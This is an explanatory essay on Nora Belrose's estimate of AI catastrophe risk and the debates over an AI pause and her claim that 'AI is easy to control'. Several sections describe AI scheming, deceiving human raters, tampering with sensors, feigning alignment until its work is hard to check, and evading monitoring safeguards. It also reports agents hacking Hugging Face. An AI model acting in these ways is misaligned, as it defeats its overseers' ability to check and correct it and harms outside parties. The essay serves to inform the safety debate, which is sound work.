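# Nora Belrose's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, and how her view changed

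## Who Nora Belrose is, and what she thought before September 2023

In November 2023, machine learning researcher Nora Belrose and her co-author Quintin Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. She does not seem to have published a different figure since.

Nora Belrose is among the best-known researchers in her field to argue that AI is unlikely to wipe out or overpower humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One kind is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Belrose counts permanent global tyranny as another. A person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is half-jokingly called p(doom). Much of the disagreement over p(doom) is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Misuse is a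 separate worry, because people can deliberately do harm with an AI that does exactly what they ask.

Belrose works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and has led that research at EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open language models. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, lists two of her earlier papers on its page *Nora Belrose*. In one, she and her colleagues attacked KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, with adversaries that won by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing better Go. The other, from March 2023, introduced the tuned lens. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each layer, the tuned lens learns a simple mathematical map that turns the layer's internal activity into a guess at the next word, so a researcher can watch the prediction form. It worked on models of up to 20 billion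 parameters and gave more reliable readings than the older logit lens. She also worked on LEACE, a technique for erasing a chosen concept from a network's internal representations, which she discussed in a long podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Nora Belrose* (2024). She describes her interest as "Building tools to read & control the minds of AI systems" on *Nora Belrose*, her profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

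### What a p(doom) figure means

A person's p(doom) depends on which event they have in mind, so comparing two people's numbers can be misleading about whether they agree. In the debate over her September 2023 essay against an AI pause (a government-enforced halt to training more powerful systems), Belrose put existential risk from "technical AI alignment failure" in the range of 1–2%. That figure excludes other dangers, such as a terrorist using an obedient model to help design a pathogen, or tyranny under human rulers. In the same debate, she called misuse "a real thing to be worried about", though she thought people generally exaggerated it, and she feared that a world government strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny. Her probability for all of these risks together must be at least as high as her figure for alignment failure alone, but she did not state it.

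The time span matters almost as much, and Belrose didn't give one for her 1–2% estimate. If the risk of extinction were 10% in every decade until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%. Hardly anyone expects the risk to stay constant, but the example shows why a figure for ten years can't be compared directly with one for the rest of the century.

A forecast also depends on whether the forecaster assumes that society will react. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that month that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it is built "without more robust alignment", as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That forecast is conditional, so someone could agree with it and still have a fairly low overall p(doom) if they thought developers would improve their methods in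 time. Belrose's figure seems to be an overall estimate. She asked her critics for some reason to expect a new kind of danger that developers could not deal with when it appeared, which suggests that she was counting on people to respond.

Even when the event, date and assumptions are fixed, a single percentage mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates them using the example of a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have firm evidence for only one star in six, so your "Belief" (Lohn's technical term for the strength of the evidence in favour) is 1/6. All three hidden sides might have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star, which is what remains after you subtract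 the evidence against it, is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance, and more rolls will not close it unless you see the hidden sides.

Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe happens, certainty that it does not, and ignorance. In his examples, the ordinary probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. A p(doom) of 25% could therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] for someone who thinks they know the odds, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] for someone who knows almost nothing.

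A 1% estimate could likewise mean [0.01, 0.99, 0], in which case catastrophe is only 1% plausible, or [0.001, 0.099, 0.9], in which case it is about 90% plausible and the forecaster has little evidence either way, though nearly all of it points against catastrophe. Belrose leans towards the first reading, since she gives reasons to expect alignment to succeed, including that people produce nearly all the data on which developers train these systems. It is unclear how much ignorance she would admit to. Lohn suggests that readers scale down an expert's certainty according to how much they trust the expert, and assign the remainder to ignorance. Someone who regards a forecaster as 30% reliable would turn a confident 1% into [0.003, 0.297, 0.7], and would still have to treat catastrophe as about 70% plausible.

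This is a good reason not to take much comfort from a low p(doom) alone, but a weaker reason to give up on probabilities. Belrose estimated 1–2% because she was comparing policies by expected value, which means weighting how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability. A range from 0.1% to 90% is an honest expression of ignorance, but it is of very little use in that calculation.

### How 1% compares

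In September 2026, p(doom) estimates reached a much wider audience than usual. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and gave his own estimate. Axios listed Hubinger's estimate alongside those of three other prominent people. Lohn cites lower estimates, including one from superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events.

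| Who | Figure | Event | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sceptics" in a study of disagreement over AI risk | 0.1% | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | Lohn |
| Median superforecaster, in a separate study | 0.38% | Human extinction | By 2100 | Lohn |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not given | Axios |
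| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Not specified | Not given | Axios |
| "Concerned" group in the same study as the sceptics | 25% | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | Lohn |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Axios |

Belrose's 1% is ten times the sceptics' figure and more than twice the superforecasters'. It looks extreme only next to the estimates of people who run or advise AI companies, or who have made the danger their main subject. Hubinger's estimate is the hardest to reconcile with hers, because he gives at least ten times her probability to AI killing everyone within a short period, which is a narrower outcome than a takeover. Her conflict with Amodei may be smaller than it looks, because someone could consistently put takeover at 1% and still think there is a one-in-four chance that AI goes very badly in some other way, such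 as through misuse.

The labels in the table are a little unreliable. Lohn complains that imprecise terms cause some of the disagreement over AI risk, yet he calls the event in the study of sceptics and concerned forecasters an existential catastrophe in one place and extinction in another. The two groups differ by a factor of 250, which is too much for definitions to explain much of the gap. Definitions alone could easily explain a gap between 1% and 2%, or even 1% and 5%.

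People outside the field tend to interpret these figures differently from the people who state them. Axios observed that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of disaster. The comparison makes low estimates look serious too, since no airline would fly with a 1% chance of a crash. Belrose herself spoke of a "tail risk of existential catastrophe" that was worth reducing through targeted regulation, such as rules that apply when tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities.

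Belrose and Pope began calling themselves "optimists" in late 2023, but the word is ambiguous. A commenter on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical response to the essay with the 1% estimate, pointed out that an optimist can be someone who thinks doom is unlikely or someone with a hopeful temperament, and that neither implies the other. A cheerful person may, for example, expect extinction and work hard to prevent it. Belrose is an optimist in the first sense, and her temperament has no bearing on whether she is right.

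### The record before September 2023

There is very little evidence of what Belrose believed earlier. No p(doom) of hers from before September 2023 seems to be public, and she doesn't seem to have said publicly that she was once more worried, or when and why she changed her mind. She may have changed it, but we can't tell when or by how much from what she has published.

Belrose's comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, which hosts much of the debate over AI risk, begin with the pause essay. She was already optimistic by then. She wrote that adjusting a neural network with the standard training methods takes almost no resources and is "sufficient for good-enough alignment", and she called Hubinger's arguments that AIs will learn to deceive their trainers "very bad". If she had ever found such arguments convincing, she had changed her mind before she joined the debate there.

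In the same comments, she said that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought AI risk to a wide readership, had aged poorly. One of its central ideas is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. She objected that its defenders argue for a weak claim, that such combinations are logically possible, and then act as if they had established a much stronger one, that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in the systems people actually build. She added that this should have been obvious when Bostrom wrote the book. We can't tell from these remarks whether she had once accepted the thesis herself.

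Her choice of research does not show what she feared either. In September 2023 she called her interpretability work "icing on the cake", a way to steer models still more effectively than ordinary training already allowed. Many others go into the field because they think that humanity cannot safely control AI without understanding it. She was also "pretty pessimistic" about the branch of interpretability that tries to trace a network's individual circuits. The attack on KataGo is also ambiguous evidence of her views, because it exposed severe hidden weaknesses in a system that outplayed every human, which a researcher could find alarming or see as a problem for engineers to fix.

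The interviews are too late to show what Belrose thought before September 2023. Wright (2024), in *Inside the Mind of AI*, recorded a conversation with her on 16 January 2024 that begins with a segment on "Nora's low score on the AI doomer test". This confirms her reputation four months after the pause essay.

The closest thing to an earlier estimate is Pope's own figure for the chance of doom, "around 5%", which he gave in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. The joint figure of 1% is lower, which suggests that Pope had become less worried by November 2023 or that he had meant something broader by "doom". We can't infer Belrose's initial estimate from his.

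## September 2023: why she thought an AI pause would raise the risk

In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree, as Reason (2023) reported. That September, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the idea. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

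In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, published on 16 September 2023, Belrose opposed a pause on two grounds. She thought governments were unlikely ever to agree on a global pause, and that a partial one would do harm. She also thought a global pause that worked would be worse than none, because the powers needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She called her opposition "disjunctive", meaning that either ground was enough on its own. She added a note explaining this at the top of the essay because so many readers had missed it.

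Belrose put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since governments let most new technologies go ahead. A blogger later republished the essay as *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, and a commenter there objected that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe. The objection is fair even on her own figures, because a 1–2% risk of existential catastrophe is far more than anyone attributes to most inventions. The blogger also introduced her as someone with "significant concerns about risks from AI".

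### Why a partial pause would backfire

Belrose thought any country could gain enormous economic and military advantages by refusing to sign a pause treaty, or by signing it and cheating. She did not see the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, because she expected advanced AI to be far more useful than chemical weapons. She thought it would probably also be more powerful than nuclear weapons, which the major powers had raced to build. She expected campaigners to get, at best, a pause in the United States and some of its allies.

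She listed the likely results, which Alexander quotes in full. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad and take less care over safety than legal ones. The least cautious researchers would work for foreign labs, often remotely. Governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead while they could. Legal labs would exploit loopholes, for instance by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Having to get official approval for experiments would slow safety researchers down. Enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller. Hostility between countries inside and outside the agreement might lead to war. Here she quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

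Belrose conceded that parts of this picture were probably wrong, and some of them conflict. Governments that let their own labs slip through loopholes are unlikely to bomb foreign data centres to enforce the same rules. But people can worry about a partial pause without thinking that AI is fairly safe. *We're Not Ready*, an essay by someone much more worried than Belrose, supports an immediate worldwide pause in principle but leaves open whether a partial one would be good.

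Most proposals for a pause would have stopped developers from training stronger models but let chip companies keep improving hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would rise 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended. Belrose feared that this hardware overhang would cause a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes so much more capable so suddenly that nobody has time to find and correct its faults. She thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment came from fast takeoffs. Without a pause, she expected gradual progress, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement. Developers could then use well-tested models to help align their slightly stronger successors.

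The overhang is a much better argument against a long pause than a short one, because at the same rate hardware would improve by only about 15% in six months. Supporters of a long pause replied that it would end only once there was a consensus that developers could proceed safely, so it need not end in a sudden rush. One commenter suggested a limit that started at about five times the computing power used to train GPT-4 and doubled every year, which would leave less hardware idle. Belrose agreed that slowing AI down in general was "a more reasonable position" than a moratorium, and that it would make the overhang a less acute problem, though still a real one.

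### The damage from early theories of doom

Belrose also argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers learn by trying methods, seeing how models behave and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could "already align pretty well". She did not count jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to say something harmful, as evidence against this. She thought jailbreaks show that a model can be manipulated, as even the best people can, not that it has bad aims.

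Her evidence was the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thought this had achieved very little and might have done net harm by spreading misleading ideas among researchers and the public. One was an analogy with evolution. Evolution produced humans who do not simply try to have as many children as possible, and pessimists infer that training could likewise produce AIs with goals their developers never intended. Another was the expectation that AIs would rigidly maximise a fixed objective. She feared that during a pause such "plausible-sounding-but-false speculations" would become orthodoxy because nobody would have the evidence to refute them.

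This is her main argument that doom narratives do harm. If she is right, they reinforce themselves, because fear leads to a pause, and the pause prevents experiments that might have shown that the fear was mistaken.

Belrose narrowed two of her claims in the republished version. She had originally cited Rohin Shah's review of work on "assistance games", in which an AI learns what people want by helping them, as evidence that they were mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Shah replied that this was not his view. The new version said only that researchers had not "significantly integrated" assistance games into modern systems. Belrose had also written that the core argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had aged "quite poorly". She replaced this with the narrower objection that language models' common sense casts doubt on his claim that specifying human values is the fundamental challenge.

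Several critics pointed out that researchers still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, and the handful of alignment researchers Alexander had asked said the same. Belrose answered that she did not literally expect a return to pure theory, only research of "considerably lower quality". That claim is more plausible but weaker. Before 2020 the field was tiny and had no capable language models, whereas researchers in a 2023 pause could still have run years of experiments on GPT-4.

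### A global pause and the risk of tyranny

Belrose spent only a few sentences of the essay on tyranny and referred readers to companion essays by Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope.

Barnett argued that a temporary pause could easily become indefinite. In 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe, so a government that demanded proof might never lift its ban. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

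He also argued that such a ban would be hard to sustain. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and a country that defied an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. Computing also gets cheaper, and researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less of it. Barnett estimated that an amount of computing that then cost about $1 million might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. To stop everyone from doing so, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers and suppress the exchange of research ideas. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain.

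Pope's essay supports Belrose less than her reference to it suggests. His main concern was that AI concentrates power even without a pause, because rich companies can build the strongest systems and a ruler can rely on an obedient AI more than on human subordinates. He thought regulation could either reduce or increase this concentration. A pause on all the leading labs would probably reduce it by letting others catch up, whereas a pause on only half of them would probably increase it.

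David Manheim, who favoured strong international regulation, was Belrose's most persistent critic in the comments. He accused her of attacking a straw man, because he wanted national rules that would lead to an international agreement, not a temporary pause in a few countries. Belrose replied that he could not assume the agreement would follow. Manheim also pointed out that treaties had limited the spread of nuclear weapons and banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without creating a world dictatorship. She answered that if efforts to stop AI worked, the chance of tyranny would be "ballpark 30-40%". She allowed that an ordinary treaty with inspections might be enough, but thought global governance would very likely be necessary.

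Alexander thought it "silly" to worry about a world dictatorship, because treaties usually fail when countries refuse to sign or don't comply, and voters would turn against a ban once it affected their laptops. He added that governments can stop things without a police state, as California has nearly done with new housing. Barnett replied that a housing ban can work despite exceptions, but a US ban on AI cannot work if someone can train the same AI in Switzerland.

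Jeffrey Heninger gives the best historical reply in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which quotes both Belrose and Barnett. He observes that US regulators made new nuclear plants uneconomical for decades while the rest of society carried on as usual. Innovation in most industries depends on a few places with the right people and money, so regulation in those places often stops it rather than moving it elsewhere. The advanced chip industry also depends on a handful of companies, which makes it easier to control. Heninger admits that most of his examples lasted about 50 years and are weak evidence about a 1,000-year pause.

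His examples make tyranny look unlikely during a pause of a few decades. They are less reassuring about the period after people could train dangerous AI on cheap computers, and that later period has become more relevant since 2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that countries build the capacity for a joint halt to frontier AI that could last for decades.

### How the answer depends on the numbers

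When a commenter asked what optimism about alignment had to do with a pause, Belrose explained that the safer AI already is, the less a pause can achieve and the more its side effects matter. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a global pause halves the risk of AI takeover but adds 1 percentage point to the risk of tyranny, and that both outcomes are equally bad.

| Takeover risk without a pause | Takeover risk with a pause | Added tyranny risk | Combined risk with a pause | Effect of the pause |
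|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | Worse by 0.5 points |
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | No difference |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 11% | Better by 9 points |

Two people could therefore agree about tyranny and still want opposite policies. Alexander reports a similar point from Manheim, who said Belrose had convinced him that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values.

But Belrose's own estimate of tyranny risk was far higher than 1%. If an enforced pause adds 30 points of tyranny risk and halves the risk of takeover, it reduces the total only if takeover risk starts above 60%. Even a pause that eliminated takeover risk would not be worthwhile unless that risk was above 30%, so someone who put it at 20% should oppose the pause too. Her opposition to a successful global pause thus depends much more on her tyranny estimate, which she argued for far less, than on her low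 estimate of alignment risk. Her 30–40% was also the total chance of tyranny under a pause, not the increase. If Pope is right that AI concentrates power anyway, some of that risk would exist without a pause, and the increase would be smaller.

### What she supported instead

Belrose supported rules tied to tests for dangerous capabilities, and a liability scheme proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. She described both the tests and the scheme as "very targeted measures". She was also open to US efforts to slow down other countries, depending on the details.

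Hanson's *Foom Liability* is about "foom", an extreme fast takeoff in which an AI improves itself in secret, its values change and it escapes its owners' control. Nobody can sue after human extinction, so Hanson wanted to penalise near misses. Owners would have to pay for certain harms even if they had been careful, and to carry insurance in case the damages exceeded their wealth. The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed amount above zero and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, including self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring and fighting the owners for control.

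Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is $10 million, M is $1 million and F is 2. The owner would pay $88 million for an accident involving three of the signs and $704 million for one involving six. Owners would have a strong reason to prevent deception or self-improvement well before a disaster. The scheme depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes, which fits Belrose's expectation of gradual progress. It would do little if the first serious failure were itself a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought the scheme might help if governments enforced it worldwide, but that would bring back much of the coordination problem Belrose saw in a pause.

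Belrose's support for publishing model weights, the numbers needed to run and modify a model, was more qualified. She thought publication could make a fast takeoff less dangerous by spreading capabilities more widely, and could improve security by letting more people inspect the models. She also favoured openness on principle. But she took misuse seriously enough to support publication only "with reservations", and took the same view of labs publishing research that makes AI more capable. Developers can't recall weights once they are public, so rules based on dangerous capabilities are compatible with open release only if models are tested for those capabilities first.

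## November 2023: the estimate of about 1%, and the reasons for it

Two months after the pause essay, Belrose and Pope launched AI Optimism, a website and initiative, with an essay called *AI is easy to control*. The essay estimated the danger from AI at 1%, "a tail risk worth considering" but not the main risk the world faces (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is much more pessimistic. He and several other critics went through the essay's arguments in early December, and Belrose answered some of them.

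Karl von Wendt (2023), in *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)*, took "optimism" to mean a tendency to give good outcomes more weight than their expected value justifies, and bad ones less. Belrose replied that she and Pope meant "an object-level belief that alignment is easy", plus a couple of ethical and political values. She also thought that AI safety experts were self-selected for pessimism. She considered herself at least as well placed to judge as they were, so being more optimistic than most of them did not bother her.

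### What the 1% covers

The essay is about the fear that humanity will lose control of AI, "leading to human extinction or a similarly catastrophic 'AI takeover'". Byrnes describes the 1% in one place as the risk of human extinction and in another as the chance that there will "ever" be a catastrophic takeover. These differ slightly, because people might survive under AI rule. Takeover fits the essay's wording better, and the estimate seems to have no end date.

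In December Belrose confirmed that the 1% figure "excludes misuse-flavored failure modes". It presumably also excludes tyranny, which she did not mention there, because a dictator with obedient AI systems is not an AI takeover. The figure therefore covers nearly the same risk as the 1–2% she had given for alignment failure in September, and the small difference is not evidence that she had changed her mind.

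It is less clear whether the 1% includes carelessness. Byrnes argued that AI takeover would be likely even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people would not use it. Some would want an AI that relentlessly pursues a goal such as making money or winning a war. Others would think it wrong to build minds that exist only to serve, or would trust safeguards that do not work. A few would welcome AI as humanity's successor, or would want to see what happened. He concluded that nobody who thought about this carefully and fairly could put the probability of takeover as low as 1%.

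Belrose treated this whole argument as one about misuse, which her estimate excluded. Someone who tells an AI to destroy humanity is misusing it, but a company that skips precautions and loses control of its system has not misused it in any ordinary sense. Byrnes later said he would call that a "catastrophic accident". If the 1% leaves out such accidents, it is an estimate of the risk when everyone who builds powerful AI makes a competent effort to control it, and the overall risk of AI takeover must be higher.

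She was not very worried about rogue systems. She argued that good people have kept bad people more or less under control for thousands of years, and considered this strong evidence that good AIs could do the same to bad ones. Other commenters raised the conquistadors and the transatlantic slave trade as counterexamples. She also weakly expected defence to have the advantage over attack, "mainly through centralization-of-power effects". This is in tension with her case against a pause, in which centralised power was the danger.

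### Training changes every weight

A neural network's behaviour depends on the values of its billions of weights. During training, developers give the network an example and measure how far its output is from what they want, a quantity they call the loss. They then calculate how the loss would change if they altered each weight slightly, and move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

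new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Gradient descent repeats this procedure over a huge number of examples.

Belrose and Pope call such a network a white box because its developers can read and change every number in it, even if they don't understand what the numbers do. Nobody can do that to a child's brain. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, they describe role models, rewards and punishments as "crude and error-prone tools" for raising children, but point out that most people still turn out reasonably well. They conclude that the far more precise tools available for AI should work at least as well.

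Byrnes thought this gave parents too much credit. He argued that children become decent mostly because they have evolved innate drives to fit in and care about others, and that saying adults shape them into kind people is almost as absurd as saying adults give them four-chambered hearts. He guessed that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code to write down, and nobody knows what those lines are. If he is right, the success of child-rearing is weak evidence about AI systems, which start without those drives. The essay had already replied that "we are the innate reward system" for AIs. Byrnes said he could not make sense of this, and Belrose explained that developers update the AI's circuitry directly. Direct updates are a powerful way to instil a drive, but developers still have to know which behaviour to reward.

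Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a model's weights is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. He thought researchers could probably understand AI systems eventually, but expected them to learn how to make the systems much more capable before they learned how to align them. He thought that reaching alignment this way would therefore require them to stop work on capabilities in the meantime. Pope, speaking only for himself, replied that Soares had missed the point, because gradient descent controls a system better than outside rewards and punishments do, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works. Belrose offered Soares a dialogue. She had already called her own interpretability work "icing on the cake", so she presumably agreed with Pope.

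Pope seems to be right on this narrow point. Developers have trained every large language model by gradient descent without understanding the result in any detail. But they also need to check whether the training worked, and until they understand more of what goes on inside the model, they have to judge mainly by its behavior.

The essay's boldest claim about training is that if an AI is secretly planning to kill you, "gradient descent will notice this". The argument is that plotting uses circuitry, and training can reduce the loss by repurposing that circuitry for useful work. This is plausible for an elaborate plot that contributes nothing to the AI's score. It is much less convincing if the AI performs well in training because it wants to survive and act later, since the hidden aim then helps reduce the loss. Belrose made most of her case against that possibility, known as scheming, in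 2024.

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, accepted much of the argument. He agreed that developers have several advantages with neural networks that parents lack, that evolution is in many ways a misleading analogy, and that gradient descent probably makes it harder for an AI to hold on to thoughts that earn it no reward. But he did not think anyone understood training well enough to treat this as strong evidence against an AI behaving well only while it knew it was being trained.

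### Controlling what the AI sees

Developers choose everything an AI reads or sees during training. They can put it in a simulated world, change something inside it, record what it does, wipe its memory and repeat the test. Psychologists cannot do this with people, who remember the last experiment and adapt. Belrose and Pope concluded that methods for controlling AI should improve much faster than methods for controlling humans.

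Soares expected this to fail with capable systems, because an AI has many ways to tell a simulation from the real world. A test that gives an AI an apparent chance to seize power is informative only if the AI believes the chance is real.

Byrnes instead objected that the essay assumed future AI would be trained like the language models of 2023. He expected powerful AI to work more like a brain, learning by trial and error and changing its own weights as it goes. A person can work out something new about string theory while lying in bed staring into space, so controlling what a brain-like AI sees would give developers only limited control over what it thinks. Experiments would also go out of date, because as soon as the AI did anything, even read the morning newspaper, its weights would differ from those the developers had tested. He asked Belrose and Pope to disavow the essay if powerful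 AI turned out to be trained in a meaningfully different way.

Belrose replied, "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and an LLM is a large language model.) She said the arguments required only that developers align the AI by adjusting its insides directly. Developers could also interrupt its reasoning, force it to explain itself in ordinary language or return it to an earlier state. To study continual learning, they could let the AI learn in various environments during the experiments and see how it changed. She admitted that this kind of learning is less stable, but said the instability damages capabilities as well as alignment. Someone would have to show why it would damage alignment much more, and in ways that developers would not notice.

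Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, took a position between the two. He wrote that if researchers had spent a year reading his mind and testing his reactions, their predictions would not become worthless because he read one newspaper. Byrnes agreed but said a better comparison was how a person's values change over years. He expected companies to want AI generalists that keep learning on the job, like a startup founder who has to master rural Florida zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness. He argued that no standard set of tests could cover every combination of subjects such an AI might learn.

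Belrose's answer works well for short periods of learning and less well for long ones. Developers can test some of the ways an AI might change over a few weeks, but a copy that has worked for years in an unusual job will have had experiences that no experiment included. Developers could keep testing the copy as it worked, but that would take constant effort, even with access to the weights.

Real-world use has also weakened the premise that developers control the environment. Marks wrote in 2023 that he was most worried about systems that developers align in the laboratory and then release into a world where many of their interactions are hard to monitor. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The incident shows that an agent can do serious harm to outsiders despite all the control its developer had during training, and returning the agent to an earlier state does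 not undo a break-in at another company. But one such incident falls far short of a takeover, and it does not refute the claim that AIs are easier to control than people.

### Learning human values

Belrose and Pope argued that human values cannot be very complicated, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and by 2023 they could give sensible moral judgements on complex actions. Belrose and Pope also argued that if an AI learns morality before it becomes dangerous, it will want to help people keep it moral as it grows more powerful.

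Soares called this an "incredibly-common conflation" of an AI that can work out what humans want with an AI that cares about what they want. Everyone agreed that a clever AI would know what humans want. Pope answered that the essay's claim was about the order in which an AI learns things. He argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so an AI should have adopted them well before it could destroy civilisation by itself.

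That is a stronger argument than the one Soares attacked, but it depends on what training rewards. Developers usually refine a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Marks worried about the gap between what "looks good to human evaluators" and what they want. An AI might learn to insert subtle errors that trick people into rating it too highly, or to tamper with the sensors they use to check its work. He argued that even if human values are easy to learn, that will not help if training consistently rewards deception.

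Marks illustrated a related problem with a thumbs-up button. Suppose that throughout training, people press the button exactly when they are happy with an answer. An AI that wants people to be happy will then behave the same as one that wants someone to press the button, so gradient descent has no basis for selecting one over the other. Marks thought both aims would be about equally simple for an AI that understood the world well. He also worried that both problems might appear suddenly as models grow, because an AI can value the button only once it knows the button exists, and can benefit from tricking people only once it is good at it.

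Marks was also puzzled by the essay's treatment of jailbreaks. Belrose and Pope wrote that jailbreaks are "themselves an AI control method", since a human uses them to make the model do something. Marks replied that a developer who wants a model never to produce racist text has failed at alignment if a user can get it to do so with a little pressure.

Belrose does not seem to have replied to Marks. Pope's point about the order of learning might help if developers stopped training early, before the AI had learned to deceive the people who rate it. Marks mentioned this possibility but wanted a stronger case that the AI's alignment would be robust enough by then.

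### Each generation helps control the next

These reasons could support a 1% estimate for AI far more intelligent than people only if control carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. According to the essay, it will, because each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and "this process can continue indefinitely", even to very high levels of capability.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought the argument worked only if each generation could ensure its successor was aligned in a fairly strong sense. He contrasted this with a weaker kind of control, in which people get useful work out of new AIs that might still be hostile, while monitoring and other safeguards prevent them from causing a catastrophe. In his counterexample, every AI smarter than humans only pretends to be aligned, and turns on humanity once its tasks have become extremely hard for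 people to check. Safeguards could work for several generations in that world without making the next generation any safer.

It is easy to underestimate how reliable each step has to be. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI goes through ten generations, each with the same independent probability p of a catastrophic alignment failure. The probability of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p)^10.

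| Chance of failure in each generation | Chance of at least one failure in ten |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 18.3% |

To keep the total risk at 1%, each step must succeed about 999 times in 1,000. A track record can't establish that, because it would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and there will be far fewer generations of AI than that. Confidence in that success rate has to come from the arguments about training, so doubts about those arguments matter a great deal.

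Assuming independence could make the total too high or too low. If the same fault would affect every generation or none, the total could be as low as the risk from a single generation. But the risk per generation may rise as AIs become more capable than the people who check them. If nine generations each carry a 0.1% risk and a tenth carries a 5% risk, the total is 5.9%.

Greenblatt's estimates were far higher than any in the left-hand column. He thought that human-level AIs, running fast and in very large numbers, would by default carry a risk of around 15%. He took seriously the hope that such AIs could do most of the safety research needed for their successors, but was unsure whether they would do enough. Ensuring that AIs one step smarter than humans are safe might take as much work as the 300 best safety researchers could do in 500 years. To finish those 150,000 years of work in two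 years, the AIs would have to replace 75,000 such researchers. He was somewhat optimistic if developers could delay for one to three years at the critical point, but thought a probability of doom below 1% needed "more of a story" about superhuman systems.

Marks agreed, and guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. He asked them for an argument beyond "it feels like this should work because of iterative design". Belrose does not seem to have given one in that discussion.

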